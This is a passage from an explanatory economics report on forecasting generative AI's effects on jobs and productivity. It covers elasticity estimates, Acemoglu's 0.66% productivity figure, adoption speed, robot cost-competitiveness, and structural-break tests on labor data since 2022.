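The loss is less than a fifth as large with the elasticity for routine tasks, and with the elasticity for nonroutine tasks, cheaper AI increases employment. The value of 0.9 is probably too low for language models, but that does not show that 4.63 is right.

The way the researchers obtained 4.63 gives further reason for caution. A large employment loss after a new patent could mean that firms easily replace workers with machines, or that the patent made machines much cheaper. No one has measured how much each patent lowered the cost of a task, so the coefficient on mean exposure alone can't separate the two. In the model, that coefficient is proportional to the unknown price change, and the coefficient on concentration is proportional to the square of that change. Dividing the first coefficient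 by the square root of the second cancels the price change. The resulting ratio rises with ν, so the researchers can solve for ν.

The published forecasts use coefficients of −8.0 on mean exposure and 4.6 on concentration. The concentration coefficient has a standard error of 1.9. If it were one standard error higher, the same formulas would give an elasticity of about 3.0 and an employment loss of 1.2% instead of 1.8%. If it were one standard error lower, no elasticity, however large, would fit. The historical data are consistent with a very wide range of values, but the forecasts have no error margins that reflect this.

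Capital's share of costs is another questionable input. In the model, capital initially accounts for 40% of the cost of every task, and AI makes all the capital in an exposed task cheaper. In a real office, much of that capital is desks, buildings and ordinary computers. If AI made up only 5% of costs, a 10% fall in its price would at first lower employment by about 0.4%, though the effect would grow as firms used more AI.

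### Two readings of exposure concentration

Patterson's *Discussion of "Technology and Labor Markets"* (2025) questions what the concentration coefficient measures. The economic model weights each task by its importance, but no one recorded such weights for historical occupations, so Schmidt and colleagues counted every task equally. The result depends on how finely the language model divides each job into tasks, and it lists about as many for a toll booth operator as for a dentist.

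Patterson asked ChatGPT for the tasks of a telephone operator in 1920 and got twelve, including plugging in cords, watching the switchboard lights and disconnecting calls. Many of these are parts of one core task, connecting calls. When she asked for weights, ChatGPT assigned 80% of the job to the five tasks most closely tied to connecting calls, which make up 42% of the list. An automatic exchange took over this core task, but the data would show a moderate effect on many tasks. A device that only recorded the length of long-distance calls would affect one minor task, and its exposure would look concentrated.

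The positive coefficient therefore has two possible explanations. Workers may have shifted their time from automated tasks to others, which is the model's assumption. Or employment may have held up because the technology affected only minor tasks, so no one needed to shift their time. Patterson suspects both are partly true.

The explanations lead to different forecasts for generative AI. Suppose a language model takes over the drafting that makes up most of a copywriter's job. On the first explanation, the copywriter can spend more time meeting clients and planning campaigns, so the job may survive. On the second, past jobs survived because machines did not take over their core work, a reason that would not apply to the copywriter.

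Schmidt responded that important work tends to appear as several entries on a task list, so it automatically gets extra weight. Papanikolaou added that the related study of machine learning found similar results with weights from O*NET. These answers are reasonable for average exposure but less convincing for concentration, because splitting a core task into several entries makes its exposure look spread out.

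The objection also affects the elasticity of 4.63, since the concentration coefficient is one of the two numbers in the ratio used to calculate it. If part of that coefficient reflects jobs whose core tasks were spared, the part due to workers moving their time is smaller, and the formula requires an even higher elasticity. Once the coefficient is about a third smaller, no elasticity satisfies the formula. Patterson suggests using a language model to weight the tasks, but Papanikolaou and Schmidt doubt that current models can produce reliable numbers.

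### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu forecasts total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The forecast does not require historical patent data. Hulten's theorem implies that, for small changes, the productivity gain equals the share of the economy's costs that a technology affects multiplied by the average saving on those costs. If a firm spends 5% of its budget on tasks that become 10% cheaper, its total costs fall by 0.5%.

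Applied to AI over ten years, the calculation is

exposed share × profitable share × cost saving = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

The first number comes from research on language models, which found that about 20% of American job tasks are exposed. The cost saving comes from experiments in which workers used generative AI. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the average saving at about 27%. This applies to labor, which makes up a little more than half of costs, so the saving on total costs is about 14.4%. (This is a single saving on each affected task, unlike the 14% yearly fall in AI prices in the other forecast.)

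The older input, the profitable share of 23%, comes from research on computer vision (software that recognizes what is in an image) by MIT FutureTech, the Productivity Institute and IBM. According to MIT, the researchers estimated that about 23% of the vision tasks firms could eventually automate would be profitable to automate within ten years. Using this share for all exposed tasks assumes that language models are profitable about as often as vision systems.

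There is good reason to doubt that the 23% share for vision systems applies to language models. A bakery that wanted a camera to spot bad loaves typically had to pay for a system trained on pictures of its own bread, and a small bakery would rarely save enough to cover the cost. The same bakery can use a general language model to answer its mail for the price of a subscription. But a hospital or bank may have to spend heavily on privacy and software before it can use a language model for its main work. The share for language models could be well above 23%, but no one can calculate it from vision systems.

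The next table changes only this number.

| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | Share of all tasks affected | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (computer vision) | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.9% |

If 50% of exposed tasks were profitable to automate, the productivity gain would more than double, to about 1.4% over ten years, or only 0.14% a year. Even if all of them were, the gain would be less than 0.3% a year. A much larger forecast therefore also requires more exposed tasks or larger cost savings. For example, if AI affected half of all tasks and cut their cost by 20%, productivity would rise by 10%.

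Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because people can tell whether the answer is right. He expected smaller savings on tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success, which lowers the forecast to less than 0.53%. He was judging the AI of 2024, and models have improved greatly since then.

A small productivity gain does not help workers much, because it creates little new work for them. If AI took over 4.6% of tasks and raised productivity by only 0.66%, AI would be close to the "so-so" technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo warned about. But some of the affected workers would keep their tasks and do them faster, so 4.6% is not a forecast of job losses.

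### Replies to the small estimate

The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out several ways AI could raise productivity. AI can improve how machines perform tasks that are already automated, such as detecting credit card fraud. It can also create new tasks and products, and speed up scientific research. Acemoglu left out improvements to already automated tasks because he thought generative AI affects different tasks than earlier digital technology did. He did not expect large scientific advances from AI within ten years. He discussed new tasks, but noted that some, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could do more harm than good.

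The history of automation supports part of this objection. Jones and Tonetti measured how automation contributed to past economic growth and conclude that growth came both from rapid improvement in machines and from using machines for more tasks. A calculation that counts a single saving on a fixed set of tasks includes little of either. The method also holds the exposure and savings from early language models constant for a decade. If newer models doubled the exposed share to 40% and half of it were profitable, the gain would be 2.9%, even with the same saving per task.

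But Jones and Tonetti give a reason not to expect explosive growth. In their model, tasks are complements, so output depends heavily on the tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links. When they hold the set of automated tasks fixed, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though the machines already in use keep improving. If AI wrote a company's contracts at no cost but people still needed months to negotiate them, writing the contracts faster would add little. Their work suggests that Acemoglu's estimate could be too low, but it doesn't support the much larger forecasts that simply extrapolate AI's rate of improvement.

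MIT quotes Acemoglu defending the result: "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years." He finds it disappointing only compared with the industry's promises, and he accepts that new applications could emerge. The multiplication is hard to fault for small changes, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use and which effects to include.

### Old wage responses and the forecast for inequality

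Acemoglu's inequality forecast relies more heavily on evidence from earlier automation. He and Restrepo had previously grouped Americans by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how automation of their tasks affected each group's wages between 1980 and 2016. The estimates include ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs and push down those groups' pay. For the AI forecast, he replaced the groups' exposure to earlier automation with their exposure to AI and kept the estimated ripple effects.

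An invented example with two groups shows how this works. Suppose past data indicate that when machines take over 4% of one group's tasks, its wages fall 2% and the other group's fall 0.8%. If AI takes over 4% of the tasks of the first group only, a gap of 1.2 percentage points opens between them. If it takes over 4% of both groups' tasks, wages fall 2.8% in each and no gap opens. (Higher productivity would then raise wages in both groups by some amount.)

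Acemoglu found that exposure to AI is spread more evenly across demographic groups than exposure to earlier automation, so he expects AI to increase inequality less. But he found no evidence that it will reduce pay inequality, and he expects the gap between income from capital and income from labor to widen. He also shows that AI could increase inequality even if it makes low-skilled workers more productive in some of their tasks.

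The ripple effects are the part most likely to change. They reflect where displaced workers went after 1980, when people leaving factories and clerical jobs often looked for work in services. People who lose work to generative AI may have different skills and look elsewhere, so they could push down wages in jobs that earlier automation didn't affect.

Schmidt and colleagues are more optimistic about pay gaps than Acemoglu because they predict that demand will shift toward lower-paid occupations, though they add that income from owning AI could still increase inequality at the top. The forecasts differ partly because Schmidt and colleagues compare occupations and assume that AI replaces mainly cognitive work, while Acemoglu compares demographic groups that each span many occupations. College graduates in their forties, for example, include both accountants and surgeons, so the group's average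 partly hides a large difference in exposure between those two jobs.

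## Adjusting the forecast for the speed of adoption

Most older estimates describe changes over a decade or longer, while an employer or a government may want to know what generative AI will do in the next three years. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of the long-run effect will occur in that time. New technologies have rarely spread at a steady pace, so dividing a ten-year effect by ten can misstate the effect in any given year.

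### From invention to employment

A technology usually changes employment only after several steps, each of which can take years. Someone shows that a machine can do a task, the machine becomes cheaper than the workers who do that task, and people start to use it. Firms then reorganize their work around the machine and find that they need more or fewer workers.

Factory electrification was slow at almost every step. *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, from the economist David Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, gives the dates. Michael Faraday discovered how to generate electricity with magnets in the early 1830s, but engineers needed about 35 more years to make the current steady enough for industry. Thomas Edison opened the first commercial power plant in 1882. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electricity supplied about 5% of the energy that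 factories used. It took until the early 1920s for electric motors to drive half of factory machinery.

Much of the delay in switching factories to electricity came from the buildings. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through heavy central shafts, so the machines had to stand close to them. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) explains that electric motors let owners spread the machines out along a production line, but owners first had to pay for a new layout. The paper describes the usual result as a J-curve, in which productivity grows slowly while firms make such investments and faster afterwards.

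Barcode adoption depended on other inventions and other companies. Norman Woodland and Bernard Silver patented the barcode in 1952, but no supermarket scanned one at the checkout until 1974, after lasers and computers had become cheap enough and the grocery industry had agreed on a common code. Even then, scanners were of little use to shops until manufacturers printed codes on their packages, and manufacturers had little reason to do so until shops had scanners.

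Personal computers spread faster, but employment still changed slowly. According to Deming and colleagues, secretarial, administrative and billing jobs have fallen by more than half as a share of American employment, but the decline took more than thirty years from 1990.

Forked Lightning cites Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. That average covers two centuries and 166 countries, and the lags have become shorter, so it is a poor forecast for generative AI. Labor effects can also come before adoption, since employers may cut hiring in anticipation of better AI.

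### One long-run effect on two paths

An adoption curve shows what share of a technology's eventual users have taken it up by each date. It is usually S-shaped, because a few people start early, most follow in the middle years and the rest come late. A common formula is

share adopted after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where m is the year in which adoption reaches half of its final level and k sets how steep the curve is.

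Suppose generative AI will eventually reduce employment in an occupation by 10%, and that the loss at any time is proportional to adoption. Adoption rises from 5% to 95% of its final level in 5 years on one path (m = 2.5, k ≈ 1.18) and in 20 years on the other (m = 10, k ≈ 0.29).

| Years from the start | Employment change, 5-year path | Employment change, 20-year path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5% | −0.7% |
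| 3 | −6.4% | −1.1% |
| 5 | −9.5% | −1.9% |
| 10 | −10.0% | −5.0% |
| 20 | −10.0% | −9.5% |

The three-year forecasts differ by a factor of almost six, although both assume the same long-run effect. Even with a carefully chosen elasticity, a forecast for the next three years can be badly wrong.

Estimating the long-run loss from early data is just as hard. A loss of 1.1% after three years fits a long-run loss of 10% on the slow path or 1.8% on the fast one.

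The forecast also depends on the delay between adoption and reorganization. If employment on the fast path lags adoption by two years, the loss after three years is 1.5% instead of 6.4%. Data on how quickly people take up generative AI are therefore not enough to adjust the forecast.

### How fast generative AI has spread

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up computers or the internet. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three.

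An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, found that generative AI was spreading through workplaces only as fast as the personal computer had. The published version (2026) found that it was spreading faster. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues their surveys, now estimates that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took.

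Generative AI spread quickly partly because the technologies it relies on were already in place. Offices had to buy and connect computers before anyone could use the internet, but most office workers already had everything they needed to use a chatbot. Fast adoption of generative AI is therefore weaker evidence that firms are reorganizing work quickly than fast adoption of computers would have been.

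The latest American figures vary widely depending on what each survey counts. In the table, the figures for people and hours come from the tracker. The figures for businesses come from the Census Bureau's survey, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and, for large firms, in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

| Measure | Date | Share |
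|---|---|---|
| People aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Work hours spent using it | August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Work hours saved by using it | August 2026 | 2.1% |
| Businesses that use any kind of AI | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Businesses with 250 or more employees that do | October 2026 | 40.7% |

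Use at work may have stopped growing. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that the tracker's figure rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. The August figure is back at the November level. Summer holidays could explain the low August reading, but a forecaster shouldn't project a steep rise from these three points.

The business figures are lower partly because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a large bank as one business each. Allen (2026), in a Federal Reserve note, compared surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the Census Bureau's count, but a survey of senior leaders implied that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026,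 though this figure apparently describes customers of the payments company Ramp, who may not be typical. Figures weighted by workers are more useful than a count of firms for forecasting employment.

### Use by workers and changes in production

Even those figures do not measure how much production has changed. If 40.5% of workers use generative AI and 5.3% of all work hours are spent with it, the average user spends about 13% of the work week on it, or five hours out of forty, and saves about two hours.

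For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did with generative AI. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the same title, in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share is at least half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks.

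Clerical and administrative workers used generative AI less than expected from their exposure scores. Bick and colleagues think that privacy and compliance rules, along with modest technical skills, may hold them back, while people with more autonomy face fewer barriers. A forecaster who applies one adoption curve to every occupation would therefore probably predict changes in clerical work too early.

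Managers report little change so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. When the Census Bureau asked American businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Executives may not notice that they would have hired more workers without AI, so these answers probably miss some of the effect.

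*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has reorganized around AI. By August 2026, AI agents that employees worked with interactively were logging six hours for each hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. But Anthropic builds the technology and employs many people who know how to use it, so its experience is better evidence of what can happen after a firm reorganizes than of how soon other firms will do so.

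### Robots that can do the work but cost too much

A technology can also stall before anyone adopts it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. But robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Robots can do many of the feasible tasks only in suitable surroundings. The researchers rated whether a robot could do each task in a space designed for robots, in an orderly shared space such as a warehouse, or in an unpredictable place such as a street. They then compared the yearly cost of getting the same amount of work from a robot and from a person. 中村 (2026) explains in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article on the study, that the cost of a robot includes its purchase price, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision.

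Welding is an example of why the total cost can be so high. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. According to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report by 최 (2026), automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. The same report says that a further 20% fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share only to 0.8%.

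If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, Anthropic expects the share to take 40 years to reach 10%. By then, robots would be about 70% cheaper (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). One forecast assumes that AI prices fall 14% a year, which would produce the same drop in about eight years.

These numbers are rough because Claude did much of the rating, nobody measured the costs in real workplaces, and the 40-year figure assumes that wages and the content of jobs don't change. The study also includes scenarios with faster progress. Still, the gap between 34% of hours and 0.3% of tasks is so wide that most of it would remain even if the estimates had large errors. Anthropic also found that jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in employment and wages over the past 50 years. Feasibility may therefore help predict which jobs will decline over decades, but it is a very poor guide to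 the next three years.

### Costs that copying does not remove

Language models avoid the most obvious cost of adopting robots, which have to be built and installed one at a time. A software company can give millions of people access to the same model at once. For a task such as drafting an email, the model is already far cheaper than the worker's time.

Employers that use a language model also have to pay for checking its output and connecting it to other software. Suppose a clerk who costs $30 an hour takes 30 minutes to process an insurance claim, so each claim costs $15. A language model does the work for $0.50, and the clerk then needs 10 minutes to check it, which costs $5. The insurer saves $9.50 per claim, but first has to spend $500,000 to connect the model to its records and train its staff.

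An insurer with 100,000 claims a year recovers that money in about six months, while one with 5,000 needs more than ten years. Even if the model were free, the small insurer would still need ten years, because most of the remaining cost per claim is the clerk's time. Cheaper connections or output that needs less checking would help it much more than cheaper models.

Evidence from current use suggests that such costs matter. Massenkoff and McCrory's study for Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but people's recorded use of Claude covered only 33%, a figure that leaves out other companies' products. Checking is a constraint even at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

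AI agents could shorten these delays because they can operate a company's existing software. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks of this kind, whereas a year earlier most were conversations. This change can make AI much more important in production without adding users, so an adoption curve that counts users would not show it.

Delivering generative AI as software therefore makes more of its feasible uses worth adopting, but not all of them. The delay in adoption should be shortest where mistakes are easy to spot and the data are already accessible, as in much programming, and longest where a firm must protect private records or answer for errors.

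### Retirement, hiring and layoffs

Many economists worry that faster adoption would make the adjustment more painful, because employers could rely less on retirements and reduced hiring. For example, if 4% of an occupation's workers leave for good each year and machines eventually reduce its employment by 30%, employers who hire no replacements would need about nine years to make the reduction without layoffs.

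Spread over 20 years, the decline is about 1.8% a year, so employers can avoid dismissals and still fill more than half of the vacancies. Over 5 years, the decline is 6.9% a year. Even if employers hire nobody, only about 18 of every 100 workers leave on their own in that time, so about 12 more have to lose their jobs.

The older evidence fits the view that workers lose more when their occupation shrinks quickly, but no study has compared fast and slow declines of the same occupation. Swedish workers in occupations that shrank over decades lost little on average, while older telephone operators in cities that switched to dial service all at once often left work or moved to lower-paid jobs.

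A slow decline also hurts people trying to enter the occupation, who in the 20-year example find nearly half of the usual openings gone each year. A fast decline closes the occupation to newcomers for five years, but then hiring recovers. It also brings cheaper products sooner, which may create jobs elsewhere, although laid-off workers may not be able to take them.

Deming and colleagues measured how much the mix of American occupations changed in each period since 1880 and found the least change between 1990 and 2017, the years that supply much of the evidence on robots and software. Workers in those years may have had unusually good chances to adjust, so a forecaster who expects generative AI to bring faster change should raise the losses that this evidence implies for people already in exposed jobs.

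The rate of decline that departures can absorb depends on the occupation. On average, retirements could cover the 0.7% cut that executives forecast over three years, but they could not cover it at a firm that closes its whole customer-service department. As online shopping grew, the number of American retail sales workers recently fell by 25% in a decade, or about 2.8% a year. That is still below the 4% who leave each year in the earlier example, so departures alone could absorb the decline unless generative AI shrank an occupation considerably faster than online shopping shrank retail sales.

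## Testing whether the old relationships broke after 2022

A forecast based on an older estimate will fail if employment no longer responds to exposure as it used to, even if the forecaster chose the estimate carefully, matched it to new exposure scores and adjusted it for speed. Economists call a lasting change in such a relationship a structural break. The data since ChatGPT's release cover about four years, which is enough to detect a very large break but often not a moderate one.

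Most tests start from a regression of employment growth on exposure, with a slope that may change after November 2022:

growth = a + b × exposure + d × (exposure × after) + error.

Here "after" is 0 up to November 2022 and 1 from then on, so the slope is b in the earlier period and b + d in the later one. If d is zero, the relationship did not change. The constant a takes a different value each year, which removes anything that affects all occupations equally.

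The meaning of d depends on which exposure measure the regression uses. Most studies use exposure to generative AI in both periods. ChatGPT did not exist in 2015, so the earlier slope reflects other differences between occupations such as accountants and roofers, and d measures what changed for the exposed occupations. To test whether older evidence transfers, a forecaster would instead need exposure to robots or software in the earlier period and exposure to generative AI in the later one. A d of zero would then mean that the same amount of exposure has the same effect for both technologies. This comparison is harder because both exposure scores must be in the same units.

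### A doubling that the test would miss

Gregory Chow's 1960 test checks for a break at a date the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the earlier and later periods, and checks whether the separate lines improve the fit by more than chance would explain. If only the slope can change, this amounts to dividing the estimated change in slope by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as a break, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

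In a hypothetical example, an occupation with 10 percentage points more exposure than another grew 0.5 points a year more slowly before November 2022 and has grown 1.1 points a year more slowly since then.

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Old slope | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| New slope | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Change | −0.6 | √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45 |

The estimated slope more than doubled, but the change is only 1.3 times its standard error, so the test does not detect a break. For an occupation with 30 points more exposure than another, the old slope predicts a relative decline of about 7% over five years, and the new slope predicts about 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.5 to +0.3, which is consistent with no change but also with an effect four times as large as before.

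A test's power is its chance of detecting a break of a given size. For 80% power, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.25 in this example, which would take the slope from −0.5 to −1.75. If the true change is 0.6, the power is about 27%, so roughly three out of four such studies would fail to detect it.

More data from before 2022 would barely improve the test. Even if the forecaster knew the old slope exactly, the smallest change the test could detect with 80% power would fall only from 1.25 to 1.12, because most of the uncertainty comes from the recent period.

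Failing to find a break therefore does not show that the relationship is stable. To show that, a forecaster should first decide how large a change would be harmless, for example 0.25 in either direction, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. The interval in the example is much too wide. Assuming stability by default is also unsafe, because the estimated effects of robots and of inventions for cognitive work have both changed sign in the past.

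### Letting the data choose the date

A researcher who chooses November 2022 as the break date after seeing a graph turn there is more likely to find a false break than the Chow test allows for. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published critical values for a test that avoids this problem. The researcher compares the periods before and after each possible break date and keeps the largest test statistic. Because the largest of many statistics is often big by chance, it has to meet a stricter threshold. For a single slope, the change must be about 3 times its standard error instead of about 2.

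The search can't include every date because, according to the manual for the statistics program Stata, there are too few observations near the ends of a series to estimate the relationship there. Researchers often leave out the first and last 15% of the data. In a quarterly series from 1990 to late 2026, that excludes the last five and a half years, so the test can't find a break in 2022. Starting the series in 2010 would move the latest possible date to about the beginning of 2024, but would discard two decades of older evidence.

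*The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026), a study of business cycles, applied this test to the correlation between information technology and GDP in the United States. The correlation fell from +0.45 to −0.12, but the break came in mid-2014, years before the study's "AI era" begins in 2021. For the electricity use of Irish data centers, the most likely break date matched the study's start date for that era, the first quarter of 2021, but with only 39 observations, the evidence was far too weak to establish a break.

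Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method to American unemployment insurance records. They calculated the approximate chance that someone in each occupation was claiming benefits in a given month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models. For each number of breaks from zero to ten, they used a program to find the dates that best divided a group's record into periods with different average risk. They then chose how many breaks to keep by applying a penalty for each additional one.

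All five groups had breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. Only the three most exposed groups had another break, between April and June 2023, and after it their risk leveled off or fell. One would expect their risk to rise if language models were putting people out of work.

The exact dates are less certain. The researchers required at least 12 months between breaks, and most of the breaks from 2020 on are exactly 12 months apart, so the rule may have determined some of the dates. The method could not have reported breaks in both April and November 2022, because they would have been only seven months apart.

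### A short period at the end of the data

Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, proposed a test for when the new period is very short, perhaps a single observation. Chow also had a test for this situation, but it requires independent, normally distributed errors. Employment data rarely meet these conditions, because a bad year for an occupation often follows another bad year.

Andrews's test compares how badly the old relationship predicts the most recent observations with how badly it predicts every earlier stretch of the same length. Suppose the data are annual, the old period runs from 1990 to 2022, and the new one runs from 2023 to 2025. The old period contains 31 runs of three consecutive years. If the errors were as large as the recent ones in only one of those runs, the chance of such a result without a break is about 1 in 31, or 3%.

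The pandemic makes this test much less useful for generative AI. Three of the 31 runs include 2020. If the old relationship predicted all three worse than it predicts 2023 to 2025, the probability is at least 3 in 31, or about 10%, so the researcher can't report a break at the usual 5% level. Leaving out the pandemic would solve this, but then the researcher has to argue that such large errors were exceptional.

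Adding older data doesn't fix the shortage of recent data. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* points out that end-of-sample tests are not consistent, so their chance of detecting a real break does not approach 100% as the series gets longer.

### Event studies and earlier trends

An event study estimates the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations separately for each quarter, instead of one slope before and one after, so it shows when the gap opened. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) used this method on American job postings from 2018 to 2025. If AI had reduced hiring, the gap should have stayed near zero until ChatGPT's release, then opened and lasted.

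Job postings for exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the decline began before 2022 and shows no clear additional break after that year. The gap stabilized after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior positions moved roughly in parallel.

An earlier trend does not rule out an effect of AI, because nobody knows how the trend would have continued. Suppose postings in exposed occupations fell 2% a quarter relative to others in both the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. AI had no effect if the earlier decline would have continued at the same rate, but it could account for all of the later decline of about 8% if the earlier one would have stopped by late 2022.

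Researchers can also check for earlier trends with placebo windows, which are periods before the technology existed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares three-year changes in employment since ChatGPT with three-year changes that ended before its release, such as the one from late 2018 to late 2021. If exposed occupations seem to suffer in the earlier window too, the method is picking up something other than generative AI. The check is sensible, but these windows start before the pandemic and end during the recovery, which makes them an unusual baseline. Passing the check is also weak evidence when there is little data, because an earlier trend, like a break, is hard to detect in a small sample.

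Whether a break appears can also depend on whether pay growth is measured in dollars or percentages. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), earnings in more and less exposed occupations followed similar trends before ChatGPT. From December 2022 to August 2025, weekly pay rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the rest. In dollars, this looks like a break in favor of exposed workers, but it may not be one in percentage terms, because those workers earn more to begin with. If the two groups had started at $1,500 and $860 a week, for example, both would have received a raise of about 7%.

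### What else changed in 2022

A clear break in late 2022 would not by itself show that AI caused it. Frank and colleagues list several other changes that affected office and computer jobs at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and raised them faster than at any time in four decades. Job postings for software developers, which had boomed during the pandemic, peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A tax change that took effect that year also required American firms to deduct developers' salaries over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the tax change's effect on employment.

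Remote work is another possible explanation, since the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that language models can help with. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that junior hiring fell in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain the decline. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also lists tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as possible explanations.

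In a regression by Frank and colleagues, the risk of unemployment in a fully exposed occupation appeared to rise by about 80% relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release. The increase disappeared when they allowed interest rates to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently.

This result casts doubt on the AI explanation but doesn't prove that interest rates were responsible. The Federal Reserve's main rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, so high rates and generative AI arrived almost together, and the regression can hardly separate their effects. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that any single other change was decisive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, object that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations, such as those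 in construction.

An article in ProMarket uses timing to separate the effect of interest rates from that of generative AI. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. A drop in job postings caused by higher rates should have begun that spring, while one caused by generative AI should have begun after November and mainly affected exposed occupations. The study covers every advertisement on the public employment service's website and reports little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT. However, firms may take seven months to cut hiring after borrowing becomes more expensive, in which case the effect of higher rates would look like an effect of AI.

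AI could have affected hiring before November 2022, but probably not across so many occupations. GitHub's Copilot, which completes lines of code, became publicly available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues point out that Copilot can't explain why the risk of unemployment also rose early among office staff, architects and lawyers. An experiment the paper cites gives some reason to doubt that employers cut hiring because they expected better AI. Employers who were shown evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

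### Gradual progress and a single date

Public awareness of generative AI rose suddenly when ChatGPT was released, but the models improved gradually. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task a leading model can complete in half of its attempts doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. At the later rate, it grows about sixteenfold in a year.

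If the effect on jobs also grew gradually, an average for the whole period since 2022 leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know. Any of the four-year histories below could produce the new slope of −1.1 in the earlier example.

| What happened to the slope after November 2022 | Average slope | Slope at the end |
|---|---|---|
| It jumped from −0.5 to −1.1 and stayed there | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| It moved steadily from −0.5 to −1.7 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
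| It stayed at −0.5 for two years, then jumped to −1.7 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| It jumped to −1.7 for two years, then returned to −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

The last history might occur if high interest rates and the end of the hiring boom had hurt exposed occupations for a while and AI had had no effect. A Chow test with the date fixed at November 2022 can't distinguish it from the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide some evidence for a later start. After they control for each firm's overall hiring, the decline among young workers in exposed occupations becomes significant only in 2024.

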